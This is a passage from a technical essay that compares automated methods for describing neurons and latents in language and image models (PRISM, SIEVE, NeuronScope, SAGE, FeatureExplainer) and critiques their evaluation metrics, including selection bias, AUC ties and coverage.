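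Clustering by topic may even make this error more likely, because the texts in a cluster of contracts share a topic as well as the word. In a mixed sample of contracts, recipes and match reports, the word is the only obvious thing the texts share.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example from a Gemma 2 model. A single label described one latent as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests pointed to informal French as the main trigger. The original label described the texts' topic and left out their language.

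In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a label that was too broad in a different way. The Neuronpedia label for a latent of Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". The latent fires on "can't", but test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, which a labeller could not discover from activating examples alone.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether a label describes what a text means or how it is written. A latent that responds to a meaning should fire however the text expresses it. The test uses a Russian sentence, an English paraphrase, and Serbian versions in the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. If the latent fails to fire on even one version, that counts against the label. The two Serbian versions differ only in script, so a latent that fires on just one of them must be sensitive to the script.

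### The same label for several clusters

A labeller that sees one cluster at a time may give two clusters the same label, or choose one so vague that it fits them all. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, therefore check the whole set of labels for duplicates and vague wording. They count a label as vague if its embedding is at least as close to a summary of another cluster as to a summary of its own. The model then writes a replacement, with the rejected label in the prompt as one to avoid. The checking and rewriting can repeat for up to ten rounds.

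Murray and colleagues' prompt also gives indirect information about the other clusters, because it lists 12 terms that are common in the cluster but rare elsewhere. It includes the titles of the cluster's three most cited papers as well. When they supplied only the titles, more labels were vague, often because the most cited papers were not typical of their cluster. PRISM may have a similar problem because it uses the most activating excerpts, which may not be typical of their cluster either.

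To test the labels, members of the research team looked at papers and journals from a cluster and chose its label from four options. They were right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 25% for guessing. The three wrong options came from randomly chosen clusters in the same field, so most were probably easy to rule out. Five clusters from one unit would be harder to tell apart because their examples may all contain the same trigger.

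When the clusters come from a single unit, a rule against duplicate labels could make a monosemantic unit look polysemantic. Its clusters should all get nearly the same label, but a labeller that must avoid duplicates would have to invent differences between them. It is safer to show the labeller several clusters together and allow it to answer that they have the same trigger.

### Testing descriptions with generated images

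Another way to catch a bad description is to create new inputs that fit it and measure whether they activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu et al., 2026) does this for image classifiers with a method called SIEVE.

SIEVE first selects which neurons to describe. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, it divides the 99th percentile of the activations by their median and keeps the neuron if the ratio is above 10. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 3 and a median of 0.1 has a ratio of 30, so SIEVE keeps it. If the median were 1, the ratio would be 3 and SIEVE would drop the neuron, because a typical image would already activate it to a third of its 99th percentile.

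For each remaining neuron, SIEVE takes the 20 most activating images and crops them to the region with the highest activation. It then clusters the crops, using the silhouette score to set the number of clusters. CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, compares the crops with a fixed list of concepts, such as 3,000 common words, and SIEVE labels each cluster with the two concepts that have the highest average similarity.

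A text-to-image model then draws new pictures of each concept. If $G$ is the set of pictures for one concept, the activation rate is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{x \in G} \mathbf{1}\{a(x) > T\}$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on picture $x$, and $T$ is the level that only 1% of images in the original dataset exceed. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Images drawn at random from that dataset would therefore have a rate of about 1%.

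For one neuron in ResNet-18, the concepts found with CLIP included "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures of beards only 26%. SIEVE removes concepts like the beard one by calculating the mean activation rate over all concepts, discarding those below it, and recalculating the mean for the rest.

### How much of SIEVE's lead comes from filtering

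On ResNet-50, SIEVE has a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP to label neurons. Ji and colleagues also removed parts of SIEVE to measure how much each one contributes:

| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |
| SIEVE without neuron selection | 77.9% |
| SIEVE without clustering | 81.5% |
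| SIEVE without the concept check | 72.9% |
| SIEVE without any of the three | 45.6% |

SIEVE leads CLIP-Dissect by 28.4 points. Removing neuron selection lowers SIEVE's rate by 8.4 points, about 30% of the lead, so filtering neurons explains only part of it. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since the rate stayed between 85.6% and 86.3% for cutoff ratios from 4 to 12.

The concept check has a larger effect, at 13.4 points, but it filters concepts by the same measure that Ji and colleagues report. If four concepts have rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, their mean is 60%, and discarding the two below the mean raises it to 85% without improving any description. They do not say that they applied the same filter to CLIP-Dissect's concepts, which would have raised its score too.

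Clustering adds only 4.8 points when both filters are in place. Ji and colleagues did not test clustering without either filter, so how much it adds on its own is unknown.

In the final layer, one can test labels without relying on the activation rate. Each neuron there corresponds to a known class, so its label can be compared with the correct answer. On two measures of similarity to the correct answer, SIEVE scored 0.791 and 0.455, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787 and 0.446. This near tie provides little evidence about clustering, because each of these neurons should have only one meaning. But it suggests that SIEVE's large lead elsewhere is not simply due to better matching of images to words.

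The activation rate also doesn't show whether a neuron's descriptions cover all its senses. A neuron with two senses can score 98% with a description of only one. The filter may remove a correct description if the image generator draws the concept badly. SIEVE's rate was 75% for a classifier trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked very different from real aerial views.

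### Clustering explanations instead of examples

NeuronScope also tests descriptions against activations, but it clusters possible explanations rather than the examples. Liu and colleagues collect texts from chat logs and web pages that strongly activate a neuron. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations that include every plausible cue, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition, with openings such as "This neuron activates when". An encoder embeds these sentences and HDBSCAN groups them. The sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a provisional description.

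NeuronScope then refines each description separately. It scores each version on held-out texts with OpenAI's simulation test, so the score is again a correlation. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones per round, for up to five rounds.

This approach could solve the problem with "only", because two sentences saying that a neuron activates on "only" have similar embeddings, whatever the topics of the original texts. However, the labeller has to notice every sense in a mixed set of examples, which clustering was meant to make easier. If the drafts miss a sense, the later steps are unlikely to recover it.

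Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models, choosing those that were active most often. The ranges below cover the four layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

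Refinement raised the average score in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. Part of the gain may be due to chance, because refinement picks the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates and the paper does not mention a separate set of texts for the final scores.

The version without refinement uses the same drafts and groups, so the comparison shows that feedback from activations helps, but not whether clustering does. Liu and colleagues also compare NeuronScope with a single-label method, but they give only examples of each, without scores.

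It is also unclear what the scores measure. The paper defines the goal as predicting activations on the texts that belong to one sense, but no step assigns texts to senses. If the simulator's texts cover all of a neuron's senses, a precise description of one sense will score poorly on the texts for the other senses. Refinement would then favour broader descriptions. The low scores on those texts could also help explain why Llama's neurons, which have the most descriptions, have the lowest scores.

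The number of descriptions is an unreliable count of a neuron's senses. The single-label method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain US cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so the neuron may have only one sense.

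For another Llama neuron, the drafts mentioned words about calculation, the starts of comments in code, and incomplete code. All six final descriptions are about code, and some are near-duplicates. Two concern the start of a comment, and two concern faulty or unfinished snippets. None mentions calculation, so NeuronScope may have lost one of the neuron's senses. The paper does not explain the omission.

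### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

SAGE has GPT-5 read the ten excerpts that most activate a latent and propose four explanations, without any clustering. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the latent, and the program measures whether it does. GPT-5 can then accept, reject or revise the explanation, or try another text. The final answer combines all the accepted explanations, so a polysemantic latent can receive several.

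Han and colleagues tested ten latents from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy by having a model write sentences from the description and counting those that brought the latent to more than half of its highest activation in the original excerpts. Predictive accuracy comes from the same kind of simulation test that NeuronScope uses. The table gives the average over the 12 layers:

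| Measure | Neuronpedia's single label | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE's lead is much larger on generative accuracy, which closely resembles the test it uses to accept explanations. On predictive accuracy, a more independent check, it leads by only 0.07. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same excerpts, but Neuronpedia's method didn't test and revise its label. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of having several descriptions.

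In one latent of Qwen3-4B, SAGE found a pattern that text embeddings would probably miss. SAGE describes the latent as responding to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". Texts about a German city, a leg injury and an astronaut have little in common, so an encoder would probably separate them. SAGE put the last three words in one description because they share a sequence of letters.

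Some statements in SAGE's answer make the description of a sense more precise instead of adding another sense. For a latent that responds to locks in computer code, the answer includes a statement that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate it. Someone who counted statements would get two senses for this latent instead of one.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, FeatureExplainer, compares several hypotheses about what activates a latent. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures and revises them to address the weakest results. If different hypotheses have similar support, it flags the latent as polysemantic and reports them all.

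In the main test, one initial label competed with hypotheses from four rounds of revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised hypothesis came first:

| Model writing the hypotheses | Latents | A revised hypothesis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

A random ranking of five candidates would put one of the four revised hypotheses first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that level, and GPT-4o mini is well below it, so these figures don't show that a typical revision is better than the initial label. Comparing the initial label directly with the final revision would be more informative.

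The case of the French latent suggests that individual tests are also noisy. Two of the revised hypotheses, worded almost identically, described informal French in discussions of technology. The prompts that should have activated the latent did so 1.4 standard deviations more strongly than the controls for one hypothesis, but 0.7 standard deviations less strongly for the other. With so few prompts, a difference in score may reflect the choice of prompts more than the quality of the hypotheses.

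This also makes "comparable support" hard to interpret. FeatureExplainer flagged one latent as polysemantic because two hypotheses, code with equations and terms from medical research, had similar average ranks. But the difference in activation between matching prompts and controls was 13 standard deviations for code and only 1 for medical research, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Both hypotheses came from before the revisions, and all the revised ones ranked below them.

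### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of clustering would use the same units, activating examples and labeller for every method, and change only how the examples reach the labeller:

| Examples given to the labeller | Descriptions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | The starting point |
| All together | 5 | Whether more descriptions help |
| Five random groups | 5 | Whether smaller groups help |
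| Five clusters | 5 | Whether grouping by similarity helps |

Each method would run once without feedback from activations and once with it, using the same number of test texts and revisions for every method. An agent such as SAGE is then the second row with feedback. Researchers would also have to describe the same units with every method, including units that SIEVE's selection step would remove, and keep the poor descriptions in the average.

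The final test should rely on texts that were not used to write or revise the descriptions. It should measure both how often matching texts activate the unit and how many of the unit's activating texts the descriptions cover. A single measure could favour one method. *FADE* (2025) measures clarity, which concerns the inputs that activate a latent, and faithfulness, which concerns the latent's effect on what the model writes. For a latent related to the word "trouble", a description based on its most activating texts did better on clarity, but descriptions based on simpler word lists did better on faithfulness.

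*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may appear to rediscover a published explanation that its language model memorised during training. Testing the agent on units without published explanations would reduce this risk.

A model with random weights would be a useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that average label scores hide differences between autoencoders trained on a normal model and those trained on a randomised one. In the randomised models, latents that fired on only a few different tokens generally had the best label scores. If clustering improved the scores as much for a randomised model, the improvement would not be evidence that clustering had found concepts the model learned.

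## Whether several descriptions score better than one

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* presents five descriptions as more accurate than a single label. In its main test, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored well above a single label, but much of that lead comes from choosing the best of five. The test also can't show whether five descriptions cover more of the concepts a neuron responds to than one does.

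### How the score works

The test comes from research on image models. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to make pictures that fit a neuron's description, then compared the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. Kopf later led the work on PRISM, which applies the same idea to text. Researchers still use CoSy for image models, as in *LINE* (2026).

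For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes ten texts of up to 512 tokens. The control set is 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks, articles and stories. The model under study processes all of these texts, and PRISM averages the unit's activation over the tokens of each one. Let $A_0$ be the $n = 1{,}000$ averages for the control texts and $A_1$ the $m = 10$ averages for the texts that fit the description. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation:

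$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0| \cdot |A_1|}$$

The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations of the control set:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b \in A_1} b - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a \in A_0} a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a \in A_0} (a - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the control activations. (The main text of an early version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* swaps the names of the two sets. Taken literally, that would give a good description a low AUC. The appendix has them the right way round.)

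Suppose four control texts have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and two texts that fit the description have activations of 0.3 and 0.8. The 0.3 activation is higher than two of the controls and the 0.8 activation is higher than three, so the AUC is 5/8, or 0.625. The mean activation is 0.55 for the matching texts and 0.40 for the controls, and the controls have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the MAD is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.36, or 0.42. If the highest control activation were 9 instead of 0.9, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would fall to −0.43. The AUC is safer because one extreme control text can reverse the sign of the MAD.

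Ties matter for latents because latents are zero on most tokens. A latent that stays at zero on every text would score 0 under the formula as printed. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win, which gives 0.5, and PRISM's code appears to do this, judging by the published averages.

In the CoSy paper, Kopf and colleagues tested the score on neurons in the last layer of four image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The score therefore separates right labels from wrong ones when a neuron has one clear meaning. But the random labels' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a wrong label could easily score 0.7.

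### The benchmark

The PRISM team compared their descriptions with single labels on about 60 units from each of four models. GPT-Explain is OpenAI's original set of labels for GPT-2 XL. Transluce, a research lab, labelled Llama's neurons with a model it had trained for the task. Output-Centric labels also draw on a unit's effect on the model's output. MaxAct is the team's own simple baseline, in which a labeller gets PRISM's prompt and the five most activating of 10,000 texts. The table gives average AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

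| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (max) | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) |
| PRISM (mean) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | – | – | – |
| Transluce | – | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |
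| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.62 (0.53–0.72) |
| MaxAct | – | 0.54 (0.46–0.63) | 0.53 (0.49–0.58) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) |

The paper also lists the same MaxAct result for GPT-2 XL as for GPT-2 small, with 11.86% of units (7 out of 59) having a positive MAD. GPT-2 small had 59 units but GPT-2 XL had 60, so someone probably copied the GPT-2 small figure into the GPT-2 XL column.

PRISM (max) clearly leads on GPT-2 XL and has a smaller lead on Llama, where its interval overlaps with Transluce's. It ties with Output-Centric on GPT-2 small's latents, and on Gemma Scope's it averages lower than all three single labels, though the intervals overlap. The paper's summary that PRISM (max) scores highest with one exception is true only if the tie counts as a win.

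PRISM (mean) instead measures how good one of the five descriptions is, on average, when picked at random. On GPT-2 XL, such a description is about as good as OpenAI's label. On the other three models, it scores lower on average than the label from any method that gives only one.

An average AUC of 0.43 for Gemma Scope is worse than chance, which seems surprising for descriptions based on activating texts. Ties may explain it. If a latent is active on 14% of the control texts and on none of the ten that fit the description, the fitting texts tie with 86% of the controls and score below the rest. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.86/2, or 0.43. Only 25% of PRISM's descriptions for these latents had a positive MAD, compared with 63% of Neuronpedia's labels, which also suggests that many of PRISM's test texts did not activate the latent.

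Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both PRISM's descriptions and the texts for testing them, so it may have interpreted a vague phrase the same way both times. The PRISM paper repeated the scoring with other models writing the texts. The scores fell slightly but the methods stayed in the same order, so Gemini's consistent reading of vague phrases is unlikely to explain the lead on GPT-2 XL.

### The best of five against one attempt

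PRISM (max) is the highest of five scores, while a single label gets only one. If five scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest has an expected value of

$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 1.16\,\sigma$$

The choice of test texts alone makes scores vary. For a description that has nothing to do with the unit, the AUC has a standard deviation of

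$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n + m + 1}{12\,n\,m}} = \sqrt{\frac{1011}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.09$$

if the ten texts are independent. Five useless descriptions would therefore average 0.50, but the best of them would score about 0.61. The true figure is probably higher, because ten texts that a model writes for one prompt tend to be alike.

Keeping only the best of several descriptions raises the average score even when the descriptions are wrong. In the PRISM team's baseline for GPT-2 XL, descriptions taken from other neurons averaged 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 average for a single OpenAI label.

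The share of units with a positive MAD is even easier to raise by picking the best of several descriptions. If each description had a 50% chance of a positive MAD, independently of the others, about 97% of neurons would have at least one positive result in five. PRISM (max), which takes the best of five descriptions, has a positive MAD for 92% of the GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 65% for GPT-Explain. That difference means little without a baseline that also takes the best of five.

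Selection does not fully explain the score of PRISM (max) on GPT-2 XL. Its AUC is well above that of the best of five wrong descriptions, and their intervals do not overlap. The averages are cleaner evidence because they involve no selection. PRISM's descriptions average 0.65 (0.61–0.69) and the wrong ones 0.52 (0.48–0.57), so at least some of PRISM's descriptions are informative about their neurons.

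Some of a neuron's descriptions also seem to be better than others. Among the wrong descriptions, the best of five scored 0.13 above the average. If PRISM's five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied by chance as much as those of the wrong ones, the best would score about 0.78. It actually scored 0.85, which suggests that the five differ in quality. We would expect this if some clusters capture what activates the neuron and others don't.

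No such baseline exists for the other three models. For Llama, PRISM (mean) is 0.52, the same as for wrong descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, and PRISM (max) is 0.71. This could mean most of Llama's descriptions are useless and a few are good, or that scores on Llama vary more by chance. Reassigning the descriptions at random for each model would help distinguish these explanations.

Scores with wrong descriptions also vary widely between neurons. With 60 neurons, an interval of 0.56 to 0.74 implies that the best-of-five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.36. Luck in choosing among five would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07. So some neurons must score close to 1 even with a wrong description, while others must score poorly with all five. A likely reason is that Gemini's texts differ from Cosmopedia's in style or length, and some neurons respond to that difference whatever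 the description. Subtracting each neuron's score with wrong descriptions from its score with its own descriptions would remove much of this variation.

### One description from the same pipeline

The comparison between PRISM's and OpenAI's labels is uneven because OpenAI's came from an older labeller and different texts. The test also measures average activation, which PRISM uses to pick its excerpts but OpenAI did not. A correct label for a word that appears once in 512 tokens may therefore score poorly.

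A better comparison is PRISM with a single cluster, which gives one description per neuron and keeps everything else the same. Although the paper names the effect of $k$ as a topic for future work, its final version includes a small test on GPT-2 XL:

| Number of clusters | PRISM (max) | PRISM (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

PRISM (max) scores 0.21 higher than OpenAI's label. A single PRISM description already scores 0.11 higher, so about half of the lead does not come from clustering.

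Going from one cluster to five raises the best score by 0.10 and lowers the average by 0.10. Picking the highest of five scores could account for most of the rise. Suppose someone tested the single description five times, with ten new texts each time, and kept the highest score. At an AUC of 0.75, the choice of texts gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the highest of five would average roughly 0.85, the same as PRISM (max). The gain from retesting would probably be smaller in practice, because a neuron that already scores close to 1 has little room to improve. Even so, the benchmark doesn't establish that the best of five clusters gives a better description than no clustering.

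The higher maximum at $k = 10$ can be explained by having more descriptions to choose from, though the PRISM team interpret it as a sign that more clusters isolate finer patterns. The best of five normal draws is expected to lie 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. Dividing the gap between maximum and mean by these numbers gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 for five clusters and 0.18 for ten. With ten clusters, then, the individual descriptions vary about as much as with five and are slightly worse on average.

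The lower average is not necessarily a fault. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to four others, five accurate descriptions will score lower on average than one description of the strongest sense. Learning about the four weaker senses would justify the lower average, but neither column shows whether the extra descriptions refer to real senses.

### What the random-sentence check leaves out

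In a second check, the PRISM team replaced the activating excerpts with random texts from C4, assigned them to clusters at random while keeping the cluster sizes, and shuffled the highlighted words. The labeller then described each cluster. PRISM (max) fell from 0.85 to 0.68 (0.59–0.76) and PRISM (mean) from 0.65 to 0.54 (0.50–0.58), close to the results for descriptions taken from other neurons.

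The check shows that the labeller needs texts that activate the neuron and doesn't score well just by writing plausible phrases. It can't show that clustering helps, because it removes the activating excerpts, the highlighting and the clusters at once. Any method that uses activating excerpts, even one that writes a single label, should lose accuracy in the same way.

The missing control is still the one with random groups of the same activating excerpts, here with the same sizes as the clusters.

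Random groups might score even higher than real clusters. Each would be a smaller version of the whole sample, so its description should resemble the one from a single cluster, which scored 0.75. Five such descriptions could average close to 0.75, well above the 0.65 for real clusters, and the best of them could match or exceed 0.85. But all five might also mean almost the same thing. A high AUC for random groups would therefore show that AUC is the wrong measure for deciding whether the extra descriptions are worth having, not that clustering is useless.

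### Why the score can't detect a missing sense

Like SIEVE's activation rate, PRISM's AUC can be almost perfect for a description that omits a sense. If the recipe and chess neuron is described only as "recipes", chess games don't appear among the ten texts and are too rare in the control set to lower the AUC much.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this kind of error. They started with a dataset in which every input is marked as containing a concept or not, and with neurons that match the concept. In the missing-labels test, they deleted about half of the concept's marks at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they roughly doubled the number of marks by adding false ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should drop in both cases. They counted how often it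 fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required over 90% in every test, both on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Here are some of the results for real neurons, averaged over vision and language models:

| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC as in CoSy and PRISM | 52.8% | 100.0% |
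| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Both of PRISM's measures fail the missing-labels test because most concepts are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 excerpts contain a concept and the neuron fires on exactly those, so its AUC is 1. If 50 of them lose their labels, the neuron still fires on every labeled excerpt. The 50 unlabeled ones join almost 100,000 controls, where they lower the AUC by only 0.00025.

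The failure matters especially for polysemantic units. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as responding to "A or B", so a description that mentions only A is too narrow. They also point out that this problem is hard to avoid with generated texts, which come from the description and so can't include anything it leaves out.

The bias probably helps PRISM in its benchmark. A description of one cluster tends to be narrower than a label for the whole unit, and it loses no points for what it omits. A single label gains no points for covering several senses, and it loses points if it is so general that some of the ten texts fail to activate the unit.

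Correlation on top and random inputs, the kind of score OpenAI used, has the opposite weakness and often fails to detect that a description is too broad. Correlation on random inputs alone passes both tests. It was also the best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. It averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD.

### Tests that use natural texts

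A test can detect a missing sense if it starts from texts that activate the unit instead of from the description. *FADE* does this with a measure called purity. A language model rates whether natural texts from across the unit's activation range clearly express the description. The rated texts are then ranked from highest to lowest activation. Purity is the average precision of this ranking, which is found by taking the share of texts so far that match at each matching text and averaging these shares.

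Suppose the four most activating texts are a recipe, a chess game, a recipe and a chess game, and no other texts are about recipes or chess. For the label "recipes", the share of texts so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so purity is 0.83. For "recipes or chess games", all four texts match and purity is 1. Purity is therefore higher when the description includes the second sense. *FADE* explicitly allows a description to name several unrelated concepts, as long as it covers everything that activates the unit.

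PRISM's AUC corresponds to a different measure in the same framework, clarity, which equals $|2 \cdot \mathrm{AUC} - 1|$, so an AUC of 0.85 is a clarity of 0.70. Clarity and purity can differ widely. One unit's description captures its main concept but has low purity because the unit also responds to other things. Among Transluce's labels for Llama's neurons, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity than the rest of the sample, and their purity was lower. Choosing labels by a single score can therefore favour those that omit one of a neuron's concepts.

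Nobody seems to have measured the purity of PRISM's five descriptions together. It would be simple to count a text as a match if it fits any of the five, then compare the resulting purity with that of the description from one cluster.

### Measuring coverage

According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, when a unit has one dominant sense and a weaker one, single-label methods almost always recover only the dominant sense. Coverage measures such omissions directly. It is the share of a unit's activating examples that at least one description accounts for. Let $H$ be a set of activating examples that the labeller never saw, and $S$ the set of descriptions:

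$$\mathrm{Cov}(S) = \frac{|\{x \in H : x \text{ fits some } s \in S\}|}{|H|}$$

A person or a language model decides whether $x$ fits $s$, without knowing which cluster $x$ would belong to. $H$ should come from the same activation range for every method, because a method that uses only the strongest examples would otherwise get an easier test.

None of PRISM's scores measures the share of a neuron's activating examples that its descriptions together explain. Liu and colleagues report "semantic coverage" for NeuronScope, but this is the number of distinct concepts that it finds for a neuron. The closest existing figure is the 50% recall that Huang and colleagues computed for OpenAI's best labels, but it covers only single labels.

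The neuron that activates on 80 recipes and 20 chess games in a corpus of 100,000 excerpts shows how coverage differs from AUC. The AUCs below are calculated by counting ties as half and assuming that generated texts activate the neuron as often as matching texts in the corpus do.

| Descriptions | Best AUC | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recipes" | about 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Five wordings of "recipes" | about 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
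| "Recipes" and "chess games" | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Numbers and codes" | about 0.53 | 1 | 0.05 |

AUC can't distinguish the first three rows, although the third is clearly the best. Coverage can't distinguish the last two, since a vague description fits everything, so it needs precision beside it. Estimating precision doesn't require rating the whole corpus. If a share $p$ of all texts activates the neuron and a share $r$ of random texts fits some description, then

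$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(S)}{r}$$

For "numbers and codes", $p$ is 0.001, coverage is 1 and $r$ is 0.02, which gives 0.05. A few hundred activating texts and a few thousand random ones would be enough for a rough estimate, but a very precise description needs more random texts because few of them will fit it.

Five descriptions also have five chances to match a text by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of texts for each description and the errors are independent, five irrelevant descriptions will cover $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, of the examples. An error rate like that is realistic. In *FADE*, GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as not expressing a concept. The remedy is the same as for the AUC, which is to measure the coverage of five descriptions from other units, $\mathrm{Cov}_0$, and correct for it:

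$$\mathrm{Cov}^*(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S) - \mathrm{Cov}_0}{1 - \mathrm{Cov}_0}$$

If coverage is 0.70 and the baseline is 0.23, the corrected value is 0.61. A single label would have a lower baseline of 0.05.

Coverage can also show what each extra description adds. For the recipe and chess neuron, "recipes" has a coverage of 0.80, "chess games" adds 0.20, and a second wording of "recipes" adds nothing. If a unit's coverage hardly rises after the first description, one label is enough, even if the five descriptions sound different.

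All this depends on a judge that can recognise a sense from its description. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls for a benchmark of units with agreed correct descriptions. For polysemantic units, the benchmark would have to list every sense, and researchers could then directly count how many a method finds. They could build part of it by adding together the activations of two latents with well-tested, unrelated meanings. The resulting unit has two known senses, so a method that returns five descriptions should cover both, and a single label that mentions only one would score lower.

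## Whether clusters are senses or products of the embedding

Clusters reflect the encoder's measure of similarity, and the unit may not respond to the same distinctions. An encoder can split one sense by topic, as with the neuron that fires on "only", or merge two senses that share a topic, and the clusters may look tidy either way.

Liu and colleagues embedded short statements about what activates neuron 2941 in the fifth layer of a Llama model, and HDBSCAN found three clusters that lie well apart in a two-dimensional plot. They conclude from this separation that the neuron is polysemantic. The plot shows that the statements differ in meaning, but it doesn't use the neuron's activations, so a neuron that responds to one trigger in three settings could produce the same plot.

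### A shared word or a shared meaning

Many neurons fire on "bank" both in texts about money and in texts about rivers. They may combine two concepts, or they may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these explanations by comparing four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
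| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection in which people have labeled each word with its dictionary sense. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the target word, then computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of sentences.

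In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar on average for one word with two meanings, such as the two senses of "bank", than for two words with the same meaning, such as "bank" and "lender". In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. If the neurons mainly encoded meaning, the words with the same meaning would have produced more similar activations.

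To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the full range of similarity:

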